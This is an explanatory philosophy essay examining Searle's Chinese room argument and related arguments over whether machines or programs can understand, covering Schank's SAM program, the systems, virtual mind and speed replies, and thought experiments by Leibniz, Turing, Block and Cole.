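# The Chinese room and the ontological argument against mind-machine identity: do they show that machines cannot understand?

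## What the arguments deny: machines, programs and understanding

The Chinese room is an argument that a computer could not understand language just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), and its name comes from a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. The ontological argument, which Beth Preston named in the title of a 1995 paper, holds that no mind could be a machine because minds and machines are different kinds of thing. "Ontological" here means "concerning what kinds of thing there are", and the argument is unrelated to the ontological arguments for God's existence.

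People draw three conclusions from arguments like these, often without noticing that there are three:

1. Running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.
2. No mind is identical with a machine.
3. No machine can understand.

Even if running a program is not enough for understanding, minds could still be machines. Searle points out that nobody expects milk from a computer simulation of lactation, yet a cow's udder is a physical mechanism and makes milk. Programs could likewise fall short of understanding while every mind was some other sort of mechanism. And even if no machine is a mind, a machine could still understand. A mind might be something a machine does, just as a journey is something a car makes and not the car itself.

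The third conclusion is much the strongest. If no machine of any kind can understand, then running a program on a machine is not enough for understanding, and anything that does understand, including a mind, is not a machine. An argument for the first conclusion would therefore have to show much more to establish the third, which Searle did not want to do.

### Three senses of "machine"

"Machine" can mean any physical mechanism, including a heart or a brain. It can also mean a device that somebody made, or a digital computer, which follows a program by operating on symbols step by step. The mind-machine hypothesis claims that minds are machines of some kind, so its meaning depends on which sense of the word is used. A person can consistently accept it for physical mechanisms and reject it for digital computers.

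At the end of his 1980 paper, Searle asks four questions about whether machines can think, and he answers yes to the first three. A machine can obviously think, he says, because we are such machines. A man-made machine could think too, if engineers could build a nervous system sufficiently like ours. Some quite different chemistry might also work, which he calls an empirical question. A digital computer can think if the term covers anything that we can correctly describe as running a program, because human beings are then digital computers, and they think. His fourth question is whether something could think *solely* in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program, and he answers no.

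So his target is the digital computer, and his claim depends mostly on the word "solely". Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program*, repeated the distinction for a general audience, writing that whether a machine could think just by implementing a program is a "completely different" question from whether a machine can think. Critics who object that brains are machines too, or that someone may one day build an artificial brain, are therefore not disagreeing with him. He even wrote that only a machine could think, so supporters who cite him for the view that machines cannot think are misreading him.

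### Programs, meaning and functionalism

A program here is a set of purely formal operations, such as printing a 0, moving one square to the left or erasing a 1. "Formal" means that the rules identify symbols only by their shape. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules that operate on form alone, while semantics is what symbols or thoughts mean or refer to. Searle illustrated the difference with his pocket calculator in a 1982 book review for The New York Review of Books. The calculator displays "9" when someone enters "3 x 3 =", but only the user understands that the numeral "9" means the number nine.

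Thoughts, unlike the numerals on a calculator, are about something. Philosophers call this intentionality, and it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the examples of a desire for chocolate and thoughts about Manhattan or Harry Potter, who does not exist. Some mental states lack intentionality, such as the undirected anxiety Searle mentions.

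A program is an abstract thing, like a recipe, and does nothing until some physical system runs it. A system that runs a program implements it (Searle's words for this relation are "instantiation" and "realization"). Very different systems can implement the same program. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked out in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

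That freedom about materials made programs attractive to philosophers of mind. Functionalism is the view that a state counts as pain, or as a belief, because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to doorstops, which can be wood or rubber because a thing is a doorstop by virtue of what it does. On this view, pain might be whatever state typically results from bodily damage and causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. The same mental state can therefore occur in very different materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability. An extraterrestrial with no neurons, for example, could be in pain. Most people welcome this result, since it would be odd to deny that an alien behaving as if in pain felt any, just because of its chemistry.

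Computationalism is the form of functionalism on which the defining roles are steps of computation, so anything that implements the right program has the corresponding mental state. Multiple realizability seems harder to accept in this form. In The New York Review of Books, Searle imagines a program that simulates the neuron firings behind thirst, running on millions of old beer cans rigged to levers and powered by windmills. At the end, a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. If being thirsty is just running the right program, and this is the right program, then the beer cans are thirsty, which Searle thinks nobody could believe.

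Disbelief that a computer made of beer cans could be thirsty may count for less than Searle supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older thought experiment by Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push each other. A visitor to a hugely enlarged brain would likewise see squirts of neurotransmitter and nothing that looked like thirst, yet brains do produce thirst. So our inability to see how some material could have a mental state is weak evidence that it has none, though the computationalist still has to explain why the beer cans would have one.

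A functionalist does not have to be a computationalist. She can say that the role of a thought includes its causal connections to eyes, hands and surroundings, and that these are more than steps in a program. The first of the three conclusions is compatible with her position, but it contradicts computationalism in the form just given, on which the right program is enough.

### Strong AI, weak AI and the Turing test

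Searle introduced the term "strong AI" for the view he was attacking, that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. He did not object to what he called "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more exactly.

Strong AI holds that running the right program is enough for understanding. In the 1980 paper, Searle attaches a second claim to it, that the program also explains how human beings understand. The first claim could be true and the second false, since a program might understand stories by a method that no human being uses. Searle takes the thought experiment to show conclusively that a program is not sufficient for understanding. The example only suggests that programs play no part in human understanding, and he admits that he has not demonstrated this. From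 here on, "strong AI" means only the first claim.

By 1982, in The New York Review of Books, the label had expanded to cover three theses: minds are programs, the biology of the brain is irrelevant to the mind, and passing the Turing test is conclusive proof of having a mind. These theses fit together slightly awkwardly. Two programs can give identical replies through quite different internal steps, so someone who thinks the internal steps determine whether a system has a mind has a reason to distrust a test based only on replies. A good argument against the Turing test is therefore not by itself an argument against computationalism.

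Alan Turing, a founder of the theory of computing, proposed his test in 1950. An interviewer questions a computer and a human being without knowing which is which. If the interviewer still cannot tell them apart by their answers after a reasonable time, we should credit the computer with thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* points out that Turing was claiming that passing the test would justify attributing thought to the computer, not defining thought. Searle attacks the stronger claim that passing the test is the same thing as having the mental states. One system that passed without understanding would refute that claim. It would weaken Turing's claim much less, because good evidence can occasionally mislead.

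### Schank's story program

By the late 1970s, some AI researchers held that their programs already understood some English. The claim that provoked Searle concerned work by Roger Schank's group at Yale. Schank and Abelson's *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) described their program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) as "capable of using scripts to understand".

A script is a stored outline of how a familiar situation normally goes. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank sketches one for restaurants from the customer's point of view. It has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes (entering, ordering, eating, exiting). Each scene is a sequence of basic actions, such as moving to a table, receiving a menu or handing over money, and each action makes the next possible. Given a sentence, the program finds its place in the chain and fills in the steps that the story left out.

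Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run* describes a story that SAM processed using a script. A hostess seats John and gives him a menu, a waiter comes over, John orders lobster, the service is quick, and John leaves a large tip and then leaves the restaurant. The story never states that John ate anything. When asked what John ate, SAM answered "Lobster", because eating comes between ordering and leaving in the script. When asked whether he enjoyed it, SAM answered "Probably".

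SAM needed additional mechanisms for some replies. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, it answered "no" and added that the hostess did, which was more helpful than a bare "no". It used a rule that Lehnert calls variation over expectation. The script fixes the fact that a customer gets a menu but lets the person who hands it over vary, so the rule treats that person as the point of the question. For "why" questions, SAM consulted a small hierarchy of goals. Getting a menu sits below ordering in that hierarchy, so SAM answered that the hostess gave John a menu "so John could order".

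SAM soon failed when a story departed from its script. Lehnert gives the example of a customer who sues a restaurant after his chair collapses. Any reader can see why he sues, but SAM had no method for answering such questions, and Lehnert lists recognizing unusual events among the problems that were far from solved. These limits don't matter to Searle, because he says his argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's programs. His thought experiment assumes a program whose answers are as good as a native speaker's, which is far beyond what SAM could do.

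In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank describes understanding as fitting new information into a previously organized view of the world. In an example from *Language and Memory* (1980), someone offered a piece of chocolate replies that she has just had an ice cream cone. To hear this as a refusal, a listener has to know what people do with chocolate and ice cream and how they feel afterwards. None of that is in the words, so Schank concluded that sensible understanding needs a memory full of facts about the world. By that standard, SAM did understand a little about restaurants.

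It is hard to say whether Schank thought his program understood in the way a person does. Schank and Abelson (1977), in *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding*, write that people and machines share the problem of making sense of what they are told, "each in their own way". Searle states in a footnote that he is not attributing the claims of strong AI to Schank himself. For a blunt version of those claims, he cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who claimed in 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings.

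### What counts as understanding

People use at least four standards when they argue about whether a machine understands. The first is competent use, which means that the system answers, summarizes and infers as a person who understood would. The Turing test measures this. The second is an internal model, an organized representation of the situation from which the system draws its answers. This is roughly Schank's standard. The third, which is more demanding, is reference to the world, so that the word "hamburger" connects, for the system itself, with hamburgers. Searle relies on this standard when he says that the man in the room knows that the English word refers to hamburgers, but in Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. The fourth is conscious grasp, the experience of knowing what a sentence means.

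SAM had some competence and a crude model. Its symbol for lobster was linked only to other symbols, not to lobsters, and Schank's definition doesn't require consciousness. Language models have since met the first standard, competent use, over a far wider range than restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that from 2022 they could write college-level essays and pass graduate school entrance exams. This competence does little by itself to settle whether anything inside the machine meets the later standards.

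Searle was impatient with such distinctions. He granted that understanding comes in degrees and kinds and has borderline cases, but said he needed only clear cases. He understood English, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and his car and adding machine understood nothing. This seems a fair answer to worries about vagueness. But those cases are clear because an English speaker meets all four standards and a car meets none. A program that has competence and a model, but neither reference nor consciousness, is not a clear case until we specify which standard applies.

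The choice also affects whether an argument is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, and that the original argument does not directly support this change. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program understands Chinese without being conscious, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog but has no language. "The man does not understand Chinese" is plainly true if it means that he has no conscious grasp of what the symbols mean. If the conclusion is then about reference, or about what a model inside the system could do, the argument has changed standards and needs another premise to connect them.

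## The Chinese room and the argument drawn from it

Searle's 1980 paper begins its argument with a general test for theories of the mind, which is to ask what it would be like if your own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. Searle applies the test to Schank's story program by imagining that he runs the program himself.

He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and he isn't confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols. The second batch comes with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The third comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. All the rules identify symbols purely by shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program,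 and the symbols he hands back answers.

A very small version of the job might go like this. (Readers of Chinese will have to pretend.) Two slips come under the door. The story slip has 约翰点了龙虾。 on it, and the question slip has 约翰吃了什么? The rule book contains three steps:

| Step | Look for | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 吃 on the question slip | Go to step 2. If it isn't there, write 不知道 and go to step 3. |
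| 2 | 点了 on the story slip | Copy the symbols that come after it, stopping at the small circle. |
| 3 | What you have just written | Push it back under the door. |

The correct output is 龙虾. The story was "John ordered lobster" and the question was "What did John eat?" Anyone who followed the steps has answered "Lobster", as SAM did.

These rules are crude. In one of Searle's examples, a customer orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A person using this table who was asked in Chinese what the customer ate would wrongly answer "hamburger". Searle assumes a much better program, and enough practice that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way, and to the people outside both sets of answers are equally good. But he understands the English, and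 it seems to him "quite obvious" that he does not understand a word of the Chinese.

Searle argues that even a cleverer program would not bring understanding with it, because a human being could follow any purely formal rules without understanding anything. The room is therefore a method for producing counterexamples, since Searle can imagine himself running any program that is proposed.

### Leibniz's mill and Turing's paper machine

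The visitor to Leibniz's mill is an obvious precursor of the man in the room. But Leibniz drew a much broader conclusion than Searle. In the passage of his *Monadology* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he infers that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to anything with parts. That would rule out brains as well as computers, so Searle, who thinks brains are machines that think, could not accept it. Searle's man also differs from Leibniz's visitor, who only watches, because he is one of the working parts and can tell us what he understands.

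Turing supplied the other half of the idea in 1948, when he described a "paper machine", a program in ordinary English for a person to carry out by hand. He wrote one that played chess. The operator receives a string such as "N–QB7", follows the instructions and writes down another string. She doesn't need to know the rules of chess, or even that the game exists. During the war, Turing had written such instructions for the clerks, then called "computers", who worked on German codes without needing to know what their calculations were for.

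The Chinese room is a paper machine for conversation. Intuitions about the chess version are less clear. Someone outside who exchanges moves with the operator has surely played a game of chess, and may well have lost. It is harder to say whether the operator played, because a game can take place in the room without the operator knowing it.

### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces Searle's reasoning to three steps. In these steps, C is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese, and a system is anything, human or otherwise, that can run a program.

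1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that any system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

This is the narrow argument. Searle's wider argument, about whether symbol manipulation can ever amount to meaning, has different premises.

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, remarked that philosophers had said relatively little about the detailed logic of such a famous argument. Two details matter here. Searle has never run a program for fluent Chinese, so his exception to strong AI is a possible case and not an actual one. And he can't know which program his opponents will pick, so the exception has to work for all of them. Spelled out, strong AI claims this:

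*There is a program C such that, necessarily, every system that runs C understands Chinese.*

Searle claims this:

*For every program C, there could be a system that runs C and does not understand Chinese.*

The second statement is the exact denial of the first, so the argument is valid.

The word "necessarily" makes strong AI easy to refute. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, points out that beheading someone is enough to kill them, even though the idea of a person surviving it isn't contradictory. Perhaps the right program is likewise enough to produce understanding reliably under the actual laws of nature. To refute this more modest claim, Searle would need a room that could exist under those laws.

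Premise 1 is about "any system" that runs C and premise 2 is about "I", so the argument needs these to be the same thing. But a computer has a processor, a memory and a stored program, and the man looks most like the processor. Schank wasn't consistent about what was supposed to understand. In a 1978 paper, he attributed understanding to the computer in the title and to the program in the text. If the thing that runs C is the man together with the rule book and the paper, that system could understand Chinese even if the man did not. Defenders of the systems reply make this argument. Unlike other critics, they accept what Searle says about the man.

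### Could the man understand without knowing it?

Hauser questions whether we should accept the man's own report that he doesn't understand Chinese. Normally a person's behavior and his own impression agree. Someone who knows no Chinese can't hold a conversation in it, and he knows that he can't. Searle designed the room so that the two conflict, then sided with the man's impression. Hauser thinks the man may understand Chinese unconsciously. He argues that ruling this out assumes that thinking is private experience on which the thinker is the final authority. Functionalists reject that assumption, so Searle can't use it against them.

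Rapaport, a computer scientist who reviewed a 2002 collection of essays on the room, sides with Hauser. He compares the man in the room to a beginner in a second language, who laboriously works out what someone has said and how to respond. She might deny that she understands the language when a native speaker would say that she does, and Rapaport thinks the native speaker's judgment should prevail. Searle could fairly doubt that the comparison helps, because the man, unlike the beginner, has nothing to say in Chinese that he is trying to find words for.

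Unlike nearly all of Searle's other critics, Restrepo (2012) agrees with him in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1* that the man's own mental properties are what matter. In *Part 2*, Restrepo applies a series of imaginary psychological tests to the man and concludes that the man does understand Chinese.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's reply to this kind of objection was to "always insist on the first-person point of view". He thought that when we say someone understands, we attribute a conscious state to them, so how things seem to the man is what we need to know. This won't persuade Hauser, who was objecting to that link between understanding and consciousness.

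A better defense of premise 2 does not depend on introspection. Suppose the man receives a slip saying in Chinese that the building is on fire. He looks up the shapes and sends back an alarmed reply, but he stays in his chair and can't warn anyone, even in English. Unconscious knowledge normally shows up somewhere in a person's behavior, but apart from following the rules, the man does nothing to suggest that he has grasped the message. A functionalist should find this fairly convincing, because functionalism defines a belief that the building is on fire partly by its tendency to make people leave. The man therefore doesn't seem to understand Chinese, though something else in the room might.

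Hauser also suspects that anyone capable of such a superhuman feat would learn the meanings in the process. He may be right, but premise 2 requires only that the man *could* run C without coming to understand, and a man who worked out the meanings would have done more than run C.

### Does the man run the program?

A different objection is that the man doesn't count as running C at all. Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, later adopted this view. In 1980 he conceded that running the same program as a brain is not sufficient by itself for having beliefs. By 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had decided that Searle's setup was irrelevant. He thought that a symbol in a computer directly causes the next step, whereas a symbol in the room causes a man to consult a book, and the man then causes the next step. Fodor proposed defining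 "running a program" to exclude cases where a person intervenes between a symbol and its effect.

Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. Fodor was saying that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to do so, and Searle could find no argument for that. I think the problem with Fodor's definition is that it implies Turing's chess operator would not be running Turing's program. It would also be odd to accept a computer made of beer cans but reject one that contains a person.

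Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, raises a subtler objection to Searle's claim that he can have "any formal program you like" in the room. Sprevak traces this claim to the Church–Turing thesis, which says roughly that a very simple idealized computer can work out anything that any step-by-step method can. He argues that the thesis doesn't support the claim, and that the claim is false.

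The thesis concerns only which answers a machine can reach, and different programs can reach the same answers. A program might have parts that must all operate at once, affecting each other as they go. One man with a pencil could calculate its whole output, but only one step at a time, and arguably he would be running a second program that imitates the first. *Kineska soba i identitet programa*, an article on Sprevak's criticism, calls it atypical because Sprevak agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room. Understanding might still consist in running some program that the room can't run.

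Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who model the mind on networks of neurons, objected that one man working alone is nothing like a brain. Searle responded by replacing him with a gymnasium full of English speakers who work in parallel, each following a small set of instructions. He said they obviously didn't understand Chinese, either individually or together. The gym can run programs that one man can't. But nobody in it runs the whole program and can report that he understands nothing, so premise 2, which is about what "I" could do, no longer applies. Searle has to rely on the claim that a crowd obviously doesn't understand.

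### Intuition and speed

Ned Block, whose commentary appeared alongside Searle's paper in 1980, wrote that the force of the original argument depends on "intuitions that certain entities do not think". Intuitions can be wrong, and Block added that we might have to adjust our concept of understanding if some robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as us. Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing it with Douglas Hofstadter.

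Searle denied that he was relying on an intuition that he doesn't understand Chinese. In a 1988 passage that Hauser quotes, he says the story reminds us of a conceptual truth, that manipulating the symbols of a language differs from understanding it. This protects the argument from Block's objection, but it undermines the usual reading of the story as evidence that symbol manipulation isn't enough for understanding. If the story only reminds us of that principle, it gives anyone who doubts the principle no independent reason to accept it.

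The Churchlands' luminous room shows how a story like the Chinese room could mislead us. James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic stands in a dark room and waves a magnet, which should produce electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so the critic concludes that Maxwell was wrong. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to see. Perhaps a man shuffling symbols by hand likewise produces something that we don't recognize as understanding because there is so little of it or it happens so slowly.

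Searle's 1980 paper offers a basis for replying to the luminous room analogy. Searle writes that formal properties have no causal powers except to produce the next stage of the program when the machine is running. Electromagnetic waves make things visible, but symbols considered purely as shapes cause nothing comparable. Whether this fairly describes a program in a running computer depends on how syntax relates to what implements it. A simpler problem with the analogy is that we know the critic is wrong about light because Maxwell's theory has independent support, whereas no theory of understanding is nearly as well confirmed. The Churchlands did show that failing to see understanding in the room is poor evidence that none is there. They didn't show that there is any, and they agreed with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese.

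The room would be slow. If a reply took a trillion elementary steps and the man completed one per second without stopping, he would need more than 31,000 years. In "Fast Thinking" (1987), Dennett argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, since a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond isn't intelligent in any practical sense. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed in 1989, holding that extreme slowness alone does not rule out thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports his view with the example of aliens who process information a thousand times faster than we do. Meeting them would not show that we had never understood our own languages.

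Maudlin seems to have the stronger argument. Dennett's point is about intelligence, while Searle's claim is about understanding, which can be slow. Searle didn't make this argument himself, according to Dennett, who complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle's only response to "Fast Thinking" had been to declare its points irrelevant, without argument.

The speed objection also undermines the strong AI position it is meant to defend. If the man fails to understand because he is too slow, then understanding requires enough speed as well as the right program, so running the program is not sufficient. Hauser thinks that following such a program by hand is probably beyond any human being, and that a man who tried to do it all from memory would almost certainly make a mistake that ruined the output. Yet he concedes in a note that this is no objection if the room is a counterexample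 to the claim that computation *necessarily* suffices for thought. Physical impossibility helps only someone defending the more modest claim about what programs do under the actual laws of nature.

### What follows if the man does not understand

If premise 2 is true, Searle has shown that carrying out a program, however good, doesn't guarantee understanding in whoever carries it out. This refutes the view that a computer's processor must understand Chinese because of the steps it performs. It does so whether or not something other than the man could be the system that understands.

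Searle also concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing, on the grounds that it has nothing he lacks in the room. The narrow argument doesn't establish this. If a woman who reads Chinese were in the room with the same rule book, she would run C just as Searle does, and she would understand every slip. So running C is compatible with understanding Chinese, and whether a particular computer is in her position or Searle's depends on what else is true of it. Most people will agree with Searle about SAM, but because of what they know about SAM rather than because of the narrow argument.

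Herbert Simon and his co-author Eisenstadt made a similar distinction in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that Searle refuted "logical" strong AI, the thesis that a program which passes the Turing test will necessarily understand. But they think he did not refute the "empirical" thesis that someone can program a computer to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding, and they claim that existing programs do meet them.

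Searle has not yet shown that there is no understanding even in his own room. To show this, he needs a reason to think that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.

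## Whether the whole system could understand when the man does not

Searle argues that because the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole room doesn't either. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), compares this step to concluding that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. Copeland objects only that the conclusion doesn't follow. He doesn't claim that the room understands Chinese, and he thinks Schank's program SAM understood nothing.

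According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols, and this system does understand Chinese. Georges Rey, who defends the reply, compares the man to a computer's central processor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Rapaport's summary, John Haugeland agrees that a processor wouldn't understand Chinese but doesn't find this very interesting.

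Searle wrote that he felt embarrassed even to answer the systems reply. He couldn't see how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" could think that a man does not understand Chinese but the man plus some "bits of paper" does. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett protested that "bits of paper" made the system sound trivial, and asked about a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff. Searle answered that he had always assumed a very large number of bits of paper. Both descriptions fit the same room, so the choice between them affects how silly the systems reply sounds but not whether it is true.

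### Memorizing the room

Searle's main answer is to have the man memorize the rules and the symbols, do every calculation in his head, and leave the room to work outdoors. Someone hands him a question about a restaurant, and he works through the rules and writes down a perfect answer. He still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger, or even that the question was about food. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because everything in the system is now in the man.

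In the original room the man was part of the system. Now the system is part of the man, and the argument goes like this:

1. The man who has memorized the program does not understand Chinese.
2. The system that runs the program is part of the man.
3. If a person does not understand Chinese, no part of that person understands Chinese.
4. Therefore the system does not understand Chinese.

This argument is valid, but it depends on premise 3. The general version of that premise is that if a person can't do something, no part of them can. Copeland calls this the "Part-Of principle" and notes that Searle never argues for it.

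Searle could do without the principle if the man and the system were the same thing, because then whatever was true of one would be true of the other. But the man can't be the same thing as the system, because if he forgot all the rules overnight, he would still exist and the system that answered in Chinese would not.

In Copeland's counterexample to the principle, AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming any of his faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. Wires carry formulas from a keyboard to that area and proofs back to a screen. The man watches the screen but doesn't understand the symbols, so part of him can prove theorems that he himself can't. Searle might insist that the man can now prove theorems without realizing it. In that case, the man's sincere denial is no evidence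 that he lacks the ability, and the memorizer's denial is no evidence that he doesn't understand Chinese.

We can also construct a counterexample about understanding from Searle's own views. One is needed because a defender of Searle could reply that turning out proofs isn't the same as understanding them, so the principle might fail for proving and still hold for understanding. Suppose surgeons transplant a Chinese speaker's living brain into an Englishman's abdomen and connect it to its own microphone and loudspeaker. Searle thinks that brains cause understanding, so the transplanted brain should go on understanding Chinese, while the Englishman wouldn't understand a word. If the brain counts as part of him, as a transplanted kidney would, then a part of a person can understand what the person doesn't.

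These cases still differ from Searle's because the kidnapped man and the Englishman are bystanders, whereas the memorizer consciously carries out every step himself. So Searle may need only the narrower principle that if a person consciously carries out every step of a process, the process creates no understanding that the person lacks. The kidnapping and the transplant don't refute this principle. But the memorization story doesn't support it either, and anyone who thinks the program creates understanding will reject the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Haugeland's objection that Searle is asking what it would be like to *implement* another mind, which needn't be anything like having that mind.

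### Two minds in one head

Searle considered the suggestion that the man who has memorized the rules contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the two subsystems are not even remotely alike, because the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

But the man is the one who knows, in English, which squiggle comes after which. If someone asked in Chinese what a hamburger was, the answer would be about beef and buns, not squiggles. Either the Chinese subsystem understands that answer, or it understands nothing and so doesn't know about squiggles either. Searle has attributed the man's knowledge of Chinese writing to the subsystem, when the question was whether the two might know different things.

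David Cole and Ned Block both compare the memorizer to a case of multiple personality, with two persons in one head. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, Block argues that the man is aware only of the English system's thoughts, such as which instruction comes next. But by following the instructions, he also implements "a real intelligent Chinese-speaking system", so his body houses two intelligent systems.

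Searle had already objected that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, since the man follows rules written in English. Block can accept that the Chinese system can't run without the English one. Dependence of this kind doesn't make two minds into one, just as a conjoined twin who relied on her sister's heart wouldn't thereby know what her sister knew.

The comparison with multiple personality explains how a Chinese-speaking mind could exist in the man's head without his noticing, but it gives us little reason to believe that one does. If a human brain supported two personalities, each would use it much as people ordinarily use their brains. We know that brains used in this way produce minds, but we don't know whether following memorized rules does.

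### The virtual mind reply

If one head could hold two minds, a mind need not be the same thing as the physical system that supports it. According to the virtual mind reply, which uses this idea, running the program may create a mind that is neither the man nor the whole physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested this reply as soon as Searle's argument appeared in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The encyclopedia gives video game characters and generative AIs such as ChatGPT as familiar models. One console can run both a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither character is the console.

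Supporters of this reply don't have to defend strong AI exactly as Searle stated it. They can concede that the system running the program doesn't understand Chinese, and claim instead that running the program creates someone who does. The narrow argument doesn't address this claim, because that argument is about whether the thing that runs the program understands.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1996) calls the man a "demon" whose only role is to help the causal process along. He suggests that the room might contain two mental systems in the same physical space, each arising from a different organization. Tim Maudlin argues more cautiously that Searle has done nothing to rule this out.

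Cole bases his argument on the answers the room would give. SAM answered questions about other people in restaurants, so it was easy to forget that the answers might come from anyone in particular. A program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle's height or breakfast, and nothing in his beliefs, memories or personality would influence them except his willingness to work hard. Cole concludes that if anyone understands those questions, it is a different person from Searle.

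Cole's own questions also suggest a reason to doubt that there is such a person. Suppose the room answers that it is five feet six and had noodles for breakfast. This isn't true of the man (unless by coincidence) or of the filing cabinets, and nobody else in the room has a height or eats breakfast. The answers look much like statements about a fictional character.

### One program that answers in Chinese and Korean

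In a 1991 paper, Cole supposes that a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The two sets of answers express different memories, beliefs and desires. We might imagine that one describes a childhood in Harbin and the other a childhood in Busan. Each set also includes a denial of any knowledge of the other language.

Call whoever understands the Chinese questions C, and whoever understands the Korean questions K. Cole's argument then goes roughly as follows:

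1. C understands Chinese but not Korean, and K understands Korean but not Chinese.
2. Nothing can both understand Korean and not understand it, so C and K are not identical.
3. If C and K were both identical with the physical system, they would be identical with each other.
4. Therefore C and K are not both identical with the physical system.

This allows one of them to be the system, but not both. But the system runs both halves of the program in the same way, so it would be arbitrary to identify it with C rather than K. Cole's conclusion that it is neither seems reasonable. Neither C nor K can be the man, since he understands neither language. So if C and K exist, a mind can be distinct from the machine that runs it, and Searle can't find out whether there is a Chinese-speaking mind by asking himself what he understands.

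The argument doesn't show that C and K exist. The only evidence for premise 1 is the content of the answers, and a bilingual novelist could produce the same evidence. She could write letters from two characters with different childhoods, each of whom claimed not to know the other's language. One person who understood both languages would have written all the letters. A defender of the systems reply could say that the room is like the novelist, a single bilingual system that keeps up two characters. Searle could say that nothing in the room understands either language, and that C and K exist only as characters in a novel do.

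The video game comparison has the same weakness. A game may describe a character as fluent in Chinese, but no one thinks the character really understands Chinese, however well its lines fit the plot. The people who wrote the lines understood them. Cole's argument requires C and K to be more real than game characters, and counting C and K as two doesn't show that they are.

### Stadiums, nations and neurons

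Searle's room has only one worker, who can tell us that he understands nothing, but other writers had already imagined systems with far more workers. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each receives binary numbers from someone nearby, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of machine thinking is "not the thinking process itself".

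The students' ignorance doesn't justify this conclusion. None of them translated the sentence, but the stadium as a whole did, so it may also have understood something that no student understood. Conversely, if every student had been fluent in Portuguese, it wouldn't follow that the stadium understood Portuguese, because the students would still have been adding binary digits without knowing that there was a sentence. A better reason for doubting that the stadium understood Portuguese is that it translated only one sentence, which even a crude program might manage.

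Block's nation of China, from 1978, is a similar system on a larger scale. Every Chinese citizen gets a list of telephone numbers. At an agreed time, certain citizens call everyone on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings calls the people on their own list, without needing to speak. The lists make the calls follow the same pattern as the neurons firing in the brain of someone who is, say, in pain. Functionalism seems to imply that the nation would then be in pain, even if no citizen felt any.

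Block used this example against functionalism, but he was also one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle. These positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because pain has to feel like something, and it is less obvious that understanding does. Someone could doubt that a nation of people connected by telephone feels pain, but accept that a similar system might understand Chinese. Searle can't separate the two this way, because he thinks understanding is a conscious state.

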